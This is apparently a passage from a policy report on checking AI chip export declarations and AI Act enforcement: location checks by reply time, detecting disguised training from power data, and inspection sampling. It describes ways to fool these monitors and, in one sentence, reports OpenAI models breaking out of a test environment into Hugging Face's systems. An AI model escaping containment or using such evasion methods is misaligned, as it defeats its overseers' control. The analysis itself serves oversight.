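Singapore has been separately investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations related to server purchases. Local police can search premises and seize records without the company's consent, so a foreign government's investigation may reveal more than an American officer's visit.

### What an exporter must certify for China

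The case-by-case licensing policy for chips up to about the level of the H200 has applied to China and Macau since 15 January 2026. Its exact limits are a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The certifications that the Bureau of Industry and Security demands in return differ greatly in how well anybody can check them:

| The exporter must show or certify | How BIS could check it |
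|---|---|
| The chips stay within the performance limits | An independent US laboratory tests a sample that it has chosen from the batch before shipment |
| Sales to China will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers | Order books and production plans, though this partly concerns the future |
| The computing power sold to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received in the same product | Sales records |
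| The recipient has adequate physical security | A site visit |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited party | Screening of names before shipment; the actual use begins later |
| The recipient screens its cloud customers, and the exporter has listed remote users from the specified countries | Mostly the recipient's own records |
| The recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Very difficult, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy |

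The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. Its test is the most reliable check, but it measures what the chip can do, which was seldom the main doubt about an H200. The certifications about military use and remote customers matter more to the purpose of the export control, but in them the exporter largely repeats what the Chinese buyer has said.

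BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to investigate a cloud company's customers. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but not how often or with what staff.

The rule does not require the buyer to accept a later visit from an American officer, although BIS could make that a condition of a particular licence. Since 2015, Germany has required advance consent to inspections for some of its arms exports. Before Germany issues a licence for small arms, for example, the foreign recipient must agree to on-site inspections in its end-use certificate. A recipient that later refuses entry has broken a written promise, which is a clearer basis for stopping further deliveries than a failed attempt to arrange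 a visit. German inspectors look mostly for rifles and similar weapons with serial numbers, held by state bodies. Advance consent would help an officer get into a data centre, but the officer would still not see what the chips were computing.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country to which they can be exported without a licence. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025, BIS moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, it announced it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, and some exporters then asked whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied.

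*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 31 May, stated that the licence requirement still applied because it predated the rule BIS was not enforcing. Genuine data centre operators that otherwise comply with the regulations may keep using the chips they already have until further notice from BIS.

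Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a commentator's estimate, not an official finding, that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. BIS interprets the rules as having required a licence for such sales, but an exporter that had read the May 2025 announcement could honestly have believed that a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary didn't need one. The exporter could have declared the buyer and the use truthfully, and the chips would still have gone to a company that the rules were meant to exclude.

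BIS now treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary more strictly than its head office. It reviews a Shanghai company's request for H200 chips case by case, but applies a presumption of denial if the request comes from that company's subsidiary in Singapore. This discourages companies from routing orders through third countries, though it also gives foreign subsidiaries a reason to hide who owns them.

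An officer checking for a hidden owner needs company registers, shareholder agreements and bank records more than access to the server room. A related rule of September 2025 would have extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates in which listed companies own at least half. In November 2025, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

### Renting chips instead of buying them

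A Chinese developer can also rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. For years, BIS held that remote access to a cloud service was not in itself an export, as Morgan Lewis notes, because no controlled item crossed a border. The data centre could truthfully declare itself the end user and Malaysia the destination, and an officer could find every server where it was declared to be, while a Chinese company did all the computing.

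In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on data centres that serve Chinese customers. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on physical shipments. The new section 744.24 controls the chips that go into the data centre, but not the rental contract. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from the embargoed countries or their foreign subsidiaries. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

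The control also covers later changes of use. For example, a data centre in Brazil might buy chips for local customers and later want to transfer them to a site that serves Chinese customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that such a transfer can need a licence even if the current holder had no part in the original export. This gives BIS a legal basis to act when an honest declaration has gone out of date, but BIS still has to detect the change.

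A tenant can try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several operators. The rule adds together linked data centres that share resources as a unified whole, but it does not appear to add together unrelated ones. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H200s from each of five independent operators and use 3,500 chips while each operator remained below the limit. Dividing the chips this way would slow down a developer that needs them all to work closely together on one model, but it would have much less effect on a developer answering many users' questions, because those jobs run separately.

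The tenant can also conceal its parent company, and an exporter that doesn't know the customer is Chinese does not need the licence. BIS would then have to show that the exporter was aware of a high probability that the customer was Chinese. Useful evidence would include a new customer with no website, payments from a Chinese bank, or an order for far more computing power than the customer's stated business could use. An officer visiting the data centre should therefore spend more time checking invoices and access records than counting racks.

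Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs and can earn money from them for years.

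## Verifying where AI chips are and what they run

An officer who counts servers in a Malaysian data centre learns where they were on the day of the visit. If each chip could prove its location every hour, BIS could also track the servers for the rest of the year, whenever they were running. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, and finding out who they are computing it for is the hardest.

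### How a reply time limits distance

Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key, which lets a distant computer confirm which chip it is communicating with. A location check combines this key with a stopwatch:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

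The operator cannot prepare a reply in advance, because nobody knows the number before the server sends it. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal travelled only through fibre. The authority should rely on the larger figure, because an operator could use radio links, whose signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

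Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A data centre just across the strait in Malaysia should easily be able to reply within that time.

Verifying a chip's location is harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, and the chip may take longer than that just to sign the number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several landmarks to narrow down a location, and notes that locating chips near such borders may need unusually high accuracy.

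### Delays, relays and stolen keys

An operator can easily slow a chip's reply. This can prevent the authority from confirming the chip's location, but it cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds only places the chip within 6,000 km, which from Singapore includes all of China. Ordinary network congestion also slows replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling.

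That guarantee no longer holds if the authority estimates distance from typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. Suppose it assumes that each millisecond of round-trip time means 50 km, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct private fibre line could reply in 10 milliseconds, and the authority would place it at 500 km. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns about such private lines and about deliberate delays, which can shift an estimated location.

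The operator cannot use a relay to get around the speed-of-light limit. A computer in Singapore can forward the random number to a chip in Shenzhen, but the number still has to reach Shenzhen and the signature has to travel back before the landmark receives a valid response.

An extracted key is much more dangerous, because the check locates the key, which may no longer be with the chip. If an engineer copies the key out of a chip, a small computer in Singapore can use it to produce the chip's signatures while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so the engineer would have to repeat this for every smuggled chip, unless a design flaw let software read the keys of a whole product line. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can also falsify the times directly.

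A chip that never replies may be broken, in a warehouse, or running in China without an internet connection. The check also provides no information about chips in transit. It is useful because it accounts for compliant chips and leaves investigators with a shorter list of missing ones. To do this, BIS needs a record of where each chip should be. In 2025, researchers recommended that companies report changes in the location or ownership of more than 100 controlled items involving a foreign party, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*.

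### How the other methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are their judgement of how reliably each method would detect a violation, and do not come from tests. The paper gives dollar figures only for the reply-time check.

| Method | What it can confirm | Rating | Who must cooperate, and the cost |
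|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | The paper trail from maker to buyer | Low | The exporter; software can do much of the reading |
| On-site inspection | The right chips are present and working that day | High | The data centre; expensive in staff and travel |
| Fixed cameras | The racks stay where they are | Medium | The data centre, mainly for installation |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Much the same as a visit, from a distance | Medium | Staff who carry the camera; cheaper than a visit |
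| Random return request | The owner can deliver a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours | High | The owner; embassies need storage and trained staff |
| Reply-time check | The chip is within a certain distance while it runs | High | The chipmaker and the operator; under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks |
| Stricter customer checks, including supply chain analysis | Who owns and controls the buyer | Medium | The exporter and the buyer; labour-intensive without software |
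| Audit of those customer checks | The exporter really made them | Medium | The exporter and an auditor |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | The declared use is plausible | Low | Little cooperation if public records are good |
| Audit of computing power supplied | How much each cloud customer used | Medium | The cloud provider, which must open its logs and bills |

Even the highest estimate of the reply-time check's annual cost is only 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and gives a less optimistic timetable of two to four years.

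The high ratings for visits and return requests look generous. If the allegations about dummy servers are true, a visit can fail badly, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of the staff they meet as well as the equipment. A smuggler could meet a return request by having a courier fly the chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, which takes well under 24 hours, but would have to do this for every request and explain the chip to customs. The burden on an honest owner is small. In one group of 1,056 controlled chips, the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

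Avellar and Grunewald treated audits of cloud computing power as a future need, but BIS's November rule on data centres with Chinese customers has since made them relevant. The rule limits capacity, so an auditor would check how many chips a customer could use at once, not how many calculations it ran over a year. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that cloud companies share information, which could expose a customer that rents 700 chips from each of five companies.

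The proposal is to check reply times routinely and follow up with a video tour or visit where something looks wrong.

### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service for customers who want to know what their chips are doing, and it now offers the service free as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that sends readings such as temperature, power and errors to Nvidia's servers. According to TechInformed, citing a Reuters report, the tool can also estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with those servers.

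The service includes a signed integrity check, which Nvidia describes in its product announcement. The chip measures its firmware and settings, signs the result with a built-in certificate and sends it to Nvidia, which compares it with the expected values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration intact, but not who is using the chip or why.

Two limits currently make the service a poor smuggling control. Installation is optional, so a smuggler would not install it. The signed check also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H200, the most powerful chip that BIS currently considers for export to China. The second limit need not be permanent, because Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working prototype of the reply-time check on the H100, which is from the same generation as the H200.

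Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own Tensor chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet has an easier task because it controls the chips, the network and the buildings.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in the US House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials can reliably verify whether the chips have been diverted.

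The bill is more flexible than the debate about tracking suggests. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the committee's text, that periodic on-site audits would also count as a mechanism and that the department chooses among the options. The department could therefore carry out the law without any landmark servers. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

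Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it among three chip bills that legislators were considering in November for the defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

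The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do the tracking, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that a rough location check is impossible, though a check that a determined smuggler can't defeat requires more.

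A more serious objection concerns security. Any function that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, and a government might later demand that the same function switch chips off. In December 2025, NVIDIA stated that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the wording it cites only rules out reading the law as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. A better reply is that a chip needs only a narrow interface to sign a random number, and that interface need not be able to change anything else.

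The industry also fears lost sales. China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning about verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, and buyers elsewhere may not want American officials to know where their chips are. But three companies that develop location technology wrote to congressional leaders that they expect better verification to speed up export approvals and so increase sales, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Both forecasts come from interested parties. The reply-time check does at least reveal only that a particular chip is running within a certain distance of a landmark.

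### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means sorting computing jobs into categories by what an outsider can observe. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) first separates AI from other work, such as graphics, and then divides AI work into training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a finished model answers users.

Training and inference use electricity differently. During inference, the chip passes text through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each of the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. In a large training run, many chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference produces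 no such rhythm because users' questions arrive irregularly. The exchanges between chips during training also leave recognisable patterns in network traffic.

The length of a run matters mainly because it limits how much computation the run can contain:

calculations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × seconds

If the 512 chips that the Malaysian bank declared for detecting card fraud were H200s, each could do about 990 trillion calculations a second. Training one model on them for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and far more than a fraud detector should need. At that rate, the chips would take more than 15 years to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs. How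 long a job runs is less useful for distinguishing training from running a model, because a chatbot service also runs for months.

Researchers have tested several ways to measure this:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that supply one H200 and measured the current.
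- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

| Measurement | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43% to 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the detector |
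| Current into one H200 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Simulated data centre power | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of runs within a day |

The fourth disguise in the second row uses low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The operator inserts short updates of this kind into long stretches of ordinary inference. The extra rule checks for the brief dip in power during each update.

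Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the data centre meter varied the amount of work in each step. In small-scale tests, it required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. At that rate, a training run that would normally cost $100 million could cost $193 million to $367 million. The extra cost might deter a company, but perhaps not a government.

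The detector that used built-in counters also wrongly flagged about 3% of periods when no training took place. If it judged every half-minute separately, a chip that only ran inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so an authority would have to look for sustained patterns instead.

The measurements also differ in whom the authority must trust. An operator's software reads the built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could replay earlier, innocent readings while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings. An external probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but somebody has to install it and guard it against tampering. BIS has no right to do that abroad unless the operator agrees.

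### Comparing the work with the declaration

A verifier can also record a chip's supply current during the declared work and raise an alarm when the chip does anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The detector was given no examples of AI training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

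The method depends heavily on an honest reference recording. If the verifier forgets to record a declared activity, the mistake is obvious, because the detector sounds an alarm almost constantly whenever that activity occurs. Deliberate corruption of the recording is much harder to notice. The verifier sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of the reference periods would exceed it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a reference of about half an hour, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all the training in one of the three test runs where training and inference shared the chip. The detector still recognised training done openly, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

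An authority that uses this method should therefore control what the chip runs during the recording. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test the method against an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector, so the method could perform worse in a real data centre.

### Proving that a declared program ran

A detector only shows whether work resembles the declaration. Several proposals would let an operator prove that it ran a particular program.

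In the simplest scheme, the chip keeps a signed record of the programs it loads and how long they run. The record can identify a program by its hash, so the authority can recognise an approved program without reading it. Logging adds little overhead if the record contains only basic readings. Rahman and Tajdari found that their counters did not measurably slow the chip. They contrast this with WAVE, another monitoring method, which uses a detailed profiling tool and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

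Another proposal is for the verifier to repeat part of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings for each stage. The verifier picks a stage at random, starts from the copy at its beginning, and checks whether the declared program produces the copy at its end. If the run has 100 equal stages, repeating one takes about 1% of the original computation. Each copy also needs storage, perhaps 1 terabyte for a model with 70 billion parameters. The verifier must tolerate small differences because chips do not always round numbers the same way. It also needs secure computers for handling the developer's model and data.

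A cryptographic proof lets anyone check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the model. The operator converts the calculation into a set of equations and produces a short proof that the calculation satisfies them. The proof is quick to check, but producing it takes far more computation than the original calculation, which makes the method impractical for routine use on large training runs.

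Repeating a stage or checking a cryptographic proof confirms that the declared program ran, but not that the chips did nothing else. To find undeclared work, the authority also has to compare the declared computation with what the chips could have done in that time. If the bank's fraud detector accounts for 60% of the work its chips did, the bank has to explain the other 40%.

### A hospital and an army

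Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and an army uses the same model on the same type of chip to summarise intelligence reports. Both are running inference, and the power use depends on how long the texts are and how many the chip handles at once, not on what they are about. Both could also produce valid proofs that they ran the declared program.

The measurements are more useful when the declared purpose implies a particular kind of work. Three months of continuous training would contradict a declaration that the chips are used only to answer customers' questions, though it would not reveal their true purpose to the authority. Kimpson and colleagues add that their meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

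Somebody has to examine the customers, contracts or texts to tell the hospital from the army. Very detailed physical measurements might eventually reveal some of this information, which also gives operators a reason to resist them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed parts of a model's design from physical signals, and others that recovered users' text from the way certain models route their work internally. An authority can reduce the privacy risk by measuring less often. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, and the simulated data centre meter needed only two readings a second.

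## Deciding how many checks to make and where

Checking a declaration means reading documents, testing the product or questioning customers, and no authority has enough staff to do this for every declaration. Each authority therefore has to decide how many products to check and how to choose them.

### How many checks it takes to find one false declaration

Suppose 2% of the providers that call their hiring tools "not high-risk" have made a false declaration. If an authority checks one tool at random, it has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. For two tools the chance is 0.98 × 0.98, and it keeps shrinking with every further check. This gives a formula for the number of checks, n:

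n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have a chance C of finding at least one false declaration, the authority needs ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) random checks, rounded up, where p is the share of declarations that are false and ln is the natural logarithm. If 2% of declarations are false, the authority needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

That calculation assumes an inspector recognises every false declaration they check. If inspectors recognise only 70% of them, the authority has to use 1.4% instead of 2% and needs 213 checks.

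| Share of false declarations | Checks if each one always succeeds | Checks if each one catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 |

The size of the market makes little difference unless the market is small. At a 2% rate, a country with 20,000 hiring tools would need 148 perfect checks and a country with 200 would need 105.

If 149 checks that never miss a false declaration find none, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of declarations are false. If the checks miss 30% of false declarations, it can be equally confident only that fewer than about 2.8% are false. Measuring the share of false declarations takes more checks than finding one case. An authority that finds eight false declarations in 400 random checks knows only that the true share is probably between 1% and 4%, even if its inspectors never make a mistake.

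### The odds for a smuggler

If BIS had picked its 174 verifications for fiscal year 2024 at random from the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong counted by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, someone who diverted 100 shipments would have faced this chance of at least one check:

1 − (1 − 174 ÷ 1,786,369)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

A smuggler would reach a 50% chance of being checked only after about 7,100 shipments. For the chance to be that high after 100 shipments, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would have to make about 12,300 checks a year in China and Hong Kong alone. That is more than eight times its yearly average worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

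BIS chooses which shipments to check rather than picking at random, and most of these exports are ordinary goods. Suppose its specialists could rule out 99% of shipments as harmless, and all 100 of the smuggler's shipments were in the remaining 1%. The same 174 verifications would give a 62% chance of checking at least one of the smuggler's shipments. But a smuggler who relabels chips as ordinary computer parts moves them into the 99% that BIS would not check.

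### Targeting, and why some checks should still be random

The gain from targeting can be just as large for software. Suppose a country has 2,000 hiring tools, 40 of them with false declarations. The authority flags 200 tools that show warning signs, such as the word "shortlist" on a website or a score in a screenshot, and 24 of these have false declarations. If the authority checks 150 of the 2,000 tools at random, it can expect to examine three of the 40 with false declarations. If it takes the 150 from the flagged tools, it can expect to examine 18.

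An authority that checked only flagged tools would miss the 16 false declarations outside that group. It would find a rate of 12% among the tools it checked but could not tell whether the rate for the whole market was 2% or 10%. Companies would also learn which words attract inspectors and stop using those words, and the authority might mistake the falling number of cases for better compliance.

BIS has no random sample to compare with its Russia-related checks, so nobody can say how much the specialists' choices contributed to the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much end-use checks improve compliance. The specialists also kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, so BIS cannot work out which warning signs led to real cases. After auditors found similar faults in 2020, BIS produced guides, but these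 covered only how to enter data.

BIS refused to assess how many risky shipments it should check. It said that the number depends on the administration's priorities and on where its officers can get access, and that a fixed target would push staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

BIS is right that a quota can reward quick visits. But it could still visit a random sample of 149 foreign buyers of AI chips, which would take only about a tenth of the checks it made in an average year. The visits would show roughly how often the chips are missing, though not what the buyers use them for.

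### Where leads come from

People who work on a product, compete with it or are affected by it often notice a discrepancy before an authority does.

| Source of the lead | What it can reveal | Record so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints under Article 85 | How a system treated a particular person | None yet on high-risk classification | Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them |
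| Whistleblowers | Internal plans and hidden functions | Strong in US fraud cases | Fear of retaliation |
| Competitors | What customers in the same market are really buying | Mixed: Brain Products lost its argument against BioSemi | An interest in harming a rival |
| Journalists | Uses that the supplier cannot see | The Guardian's article led Microsoft to evidence that its first review had missed | They cover few products, mostly from well-known companies |
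| Researchers | Differences between claims and behaviour across many products | Road tests revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions; a comparison of 119 medical devices found 15 discrepancies | Results can take years |
| Software that compares websites with registers | Undeclared uses in public marketing | Untried under the AI Act | False alarms, and companies that word their websites carefully |

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, complaints from individuals will be "an essential contribution" to enforcement. The best complaint about the CV tool would probably come from a recruiter or a trade union, because they can see the score.

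The AI Office has opened three channels of its own for complaints and reports, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anyone can complain about matters that the Office alone supervises. Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about that model's documentation, copyright policy or security. People who work with an AI provider can report it confidentially, and this channel is the most likely to bring in evidence that a declared purpose is false.

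The best figures on whistleblowers come from the US False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money. Such suits made up about 70% of cases in 2022 and brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered, according to researchers cited by Export Compliance Daily. The researchers want Congress to allow similar suits over export violations and to set up a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, modelled on that of the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty. They also warn that slow responses have weakened other programmes.

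These figures show that insiders can supply most of an authority's important cases, but those insiders had a financial reason to come forward. Article 87 of the AI Act protects whistleblowers but does not give them a share of the fine. European authorities should therefore expect fewer tips than the American record suggests.

An authority that waits for leads may also be the last to hear of a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

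Automated comparison is the only source in the table that an authority can run whenever it likes. It suits undeclared hiring tools, whose makers have to advertise to employers. The authority should first try the software on products it has already checked by hand, to count the false alarms. It should also record where every lead came from and how the check ended, so that after a year or two it can move its inspectors to the sources that proved reliable.

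### When a false declaration pays

A company that weighs up a false declaration can compare what it saves with what it risks:

expected penalty = chance of a check × chance that the check succeeds × fine

In its original impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission put the maximum compliance cost at €10,000 per company. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, the Commission has since said that several of the costs could be higher. The CV company, with a turnover of €4 million, faces a fine of at most €120,000. If a check succeeds 70% of the time, the expected penalty exceeds €10,000 only if the chance of a check is above 10,000 ÷ (0.7 × 120,000), or about 12%.

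| Saved by the lighter class | Fine | Chance of a check needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €120,000 | 12% |
| €10,000 | €30,000 | 48% |
| €50,000 | €120,000 | 60% |
| €100,000 | €120,000 | Even a certain check would not be enough |

The figures in the table apply if the company keeps what it saved before the check. If it must then spend the same amount on compliance, the first figure falls to 11%. The chance of a check should be counted over the whole time the product is on sale, so a company whose authority checks 3% of tools each year faces about an 11% chance over four years.

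Authorities may well impose less than the maximum fine, especially on a first offender, but an order to withdraw the product can cost a company more than the fine. If three months off the market cost the CV company another €300,000 in profit, a 3.4% chance of a check would outweigh a €10,000 saving. An authority with few inspectors will therefore deter more by acting quickly on the cases it finds, and publishing them, than by seeking slightly larger fines.

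Large companies are easier to deter. One with a turnover of €2 billion risks a €60 million fine, so a 2.4% chance of a check is enough to outweigh a saving of €1 million. This arithmetic doesn't apply to a provider that has honestly misread the rules. Clear guidelines would help that provider more than extra inspections.

### Who is available to make the checks

EU member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27. As of 17 June 2026, according to a Future of Life Institute overview, nine states had named both a market surveillance authority and a "notifying authority", which appoints the bodies that assess products before sale. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had named neither.

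Germany has since moved from the middle group to the first, which now has at least ten members. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced in July that it was taking the central role in implementing the AI Act with immediate effect (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026).

A country may have named an authority that is not yet operating. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law named the Agency for Digital Government in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two sources may be referring to different duties under the Act, but a Danish job applicant who wanted to complain would have had trouble finding out where to do it.

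Counts of market surveillance authorities vary widely with the definition used. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 in 30 European countries. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, includes every body that already polices products such as toys, lifts and boats, and even the Greek recycling agency. Neither count covers how many of these bodies employ someone who can test an AI system. CMS doubts that most of them could understand a system's source code.

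Figures on staff are even scarcer. The Act requires "adequate" human resources, but there appears to be no public total of staff at the national authorities. In Germany, the government plans no further posts for the part of the Bundesnetzagentur that handles digital services and platforms, although the agency now also supervises compliance with the AI Act and the EU's Data Act. *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) describes a huge gap between its staff and its calculated need.

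The EU AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the New York Times put the office's safety unit at about 40, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These people have to monitor the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control, so few of them are likely to have time to check a chatbot's terms of service.

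### A year's work for five inspectors

Suppose a national authority has five inspectors for the 2,000 hiring tools, which gives it about 1,000 working days a year. It might divide them like this:

| Work | Products | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investigation of the best complaints and tips | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| Comparing documents for tools with warning signs | 120 | 2 | 240 |
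| Testing the most suspicious of those tools | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Random sample: documents and a product test | 30 | 7 | 210 |
| Reserve | | | 25 |

The authority tests every tool in the random sample, because comparing documents alone would miss companies that keep their paperwork consistent with a false declaration, and so would underestimate how common false declarations are. The 120 flagged tools and 30 random ones should together include about 15 false declarations, compared with three among 150 tools chosen at random.

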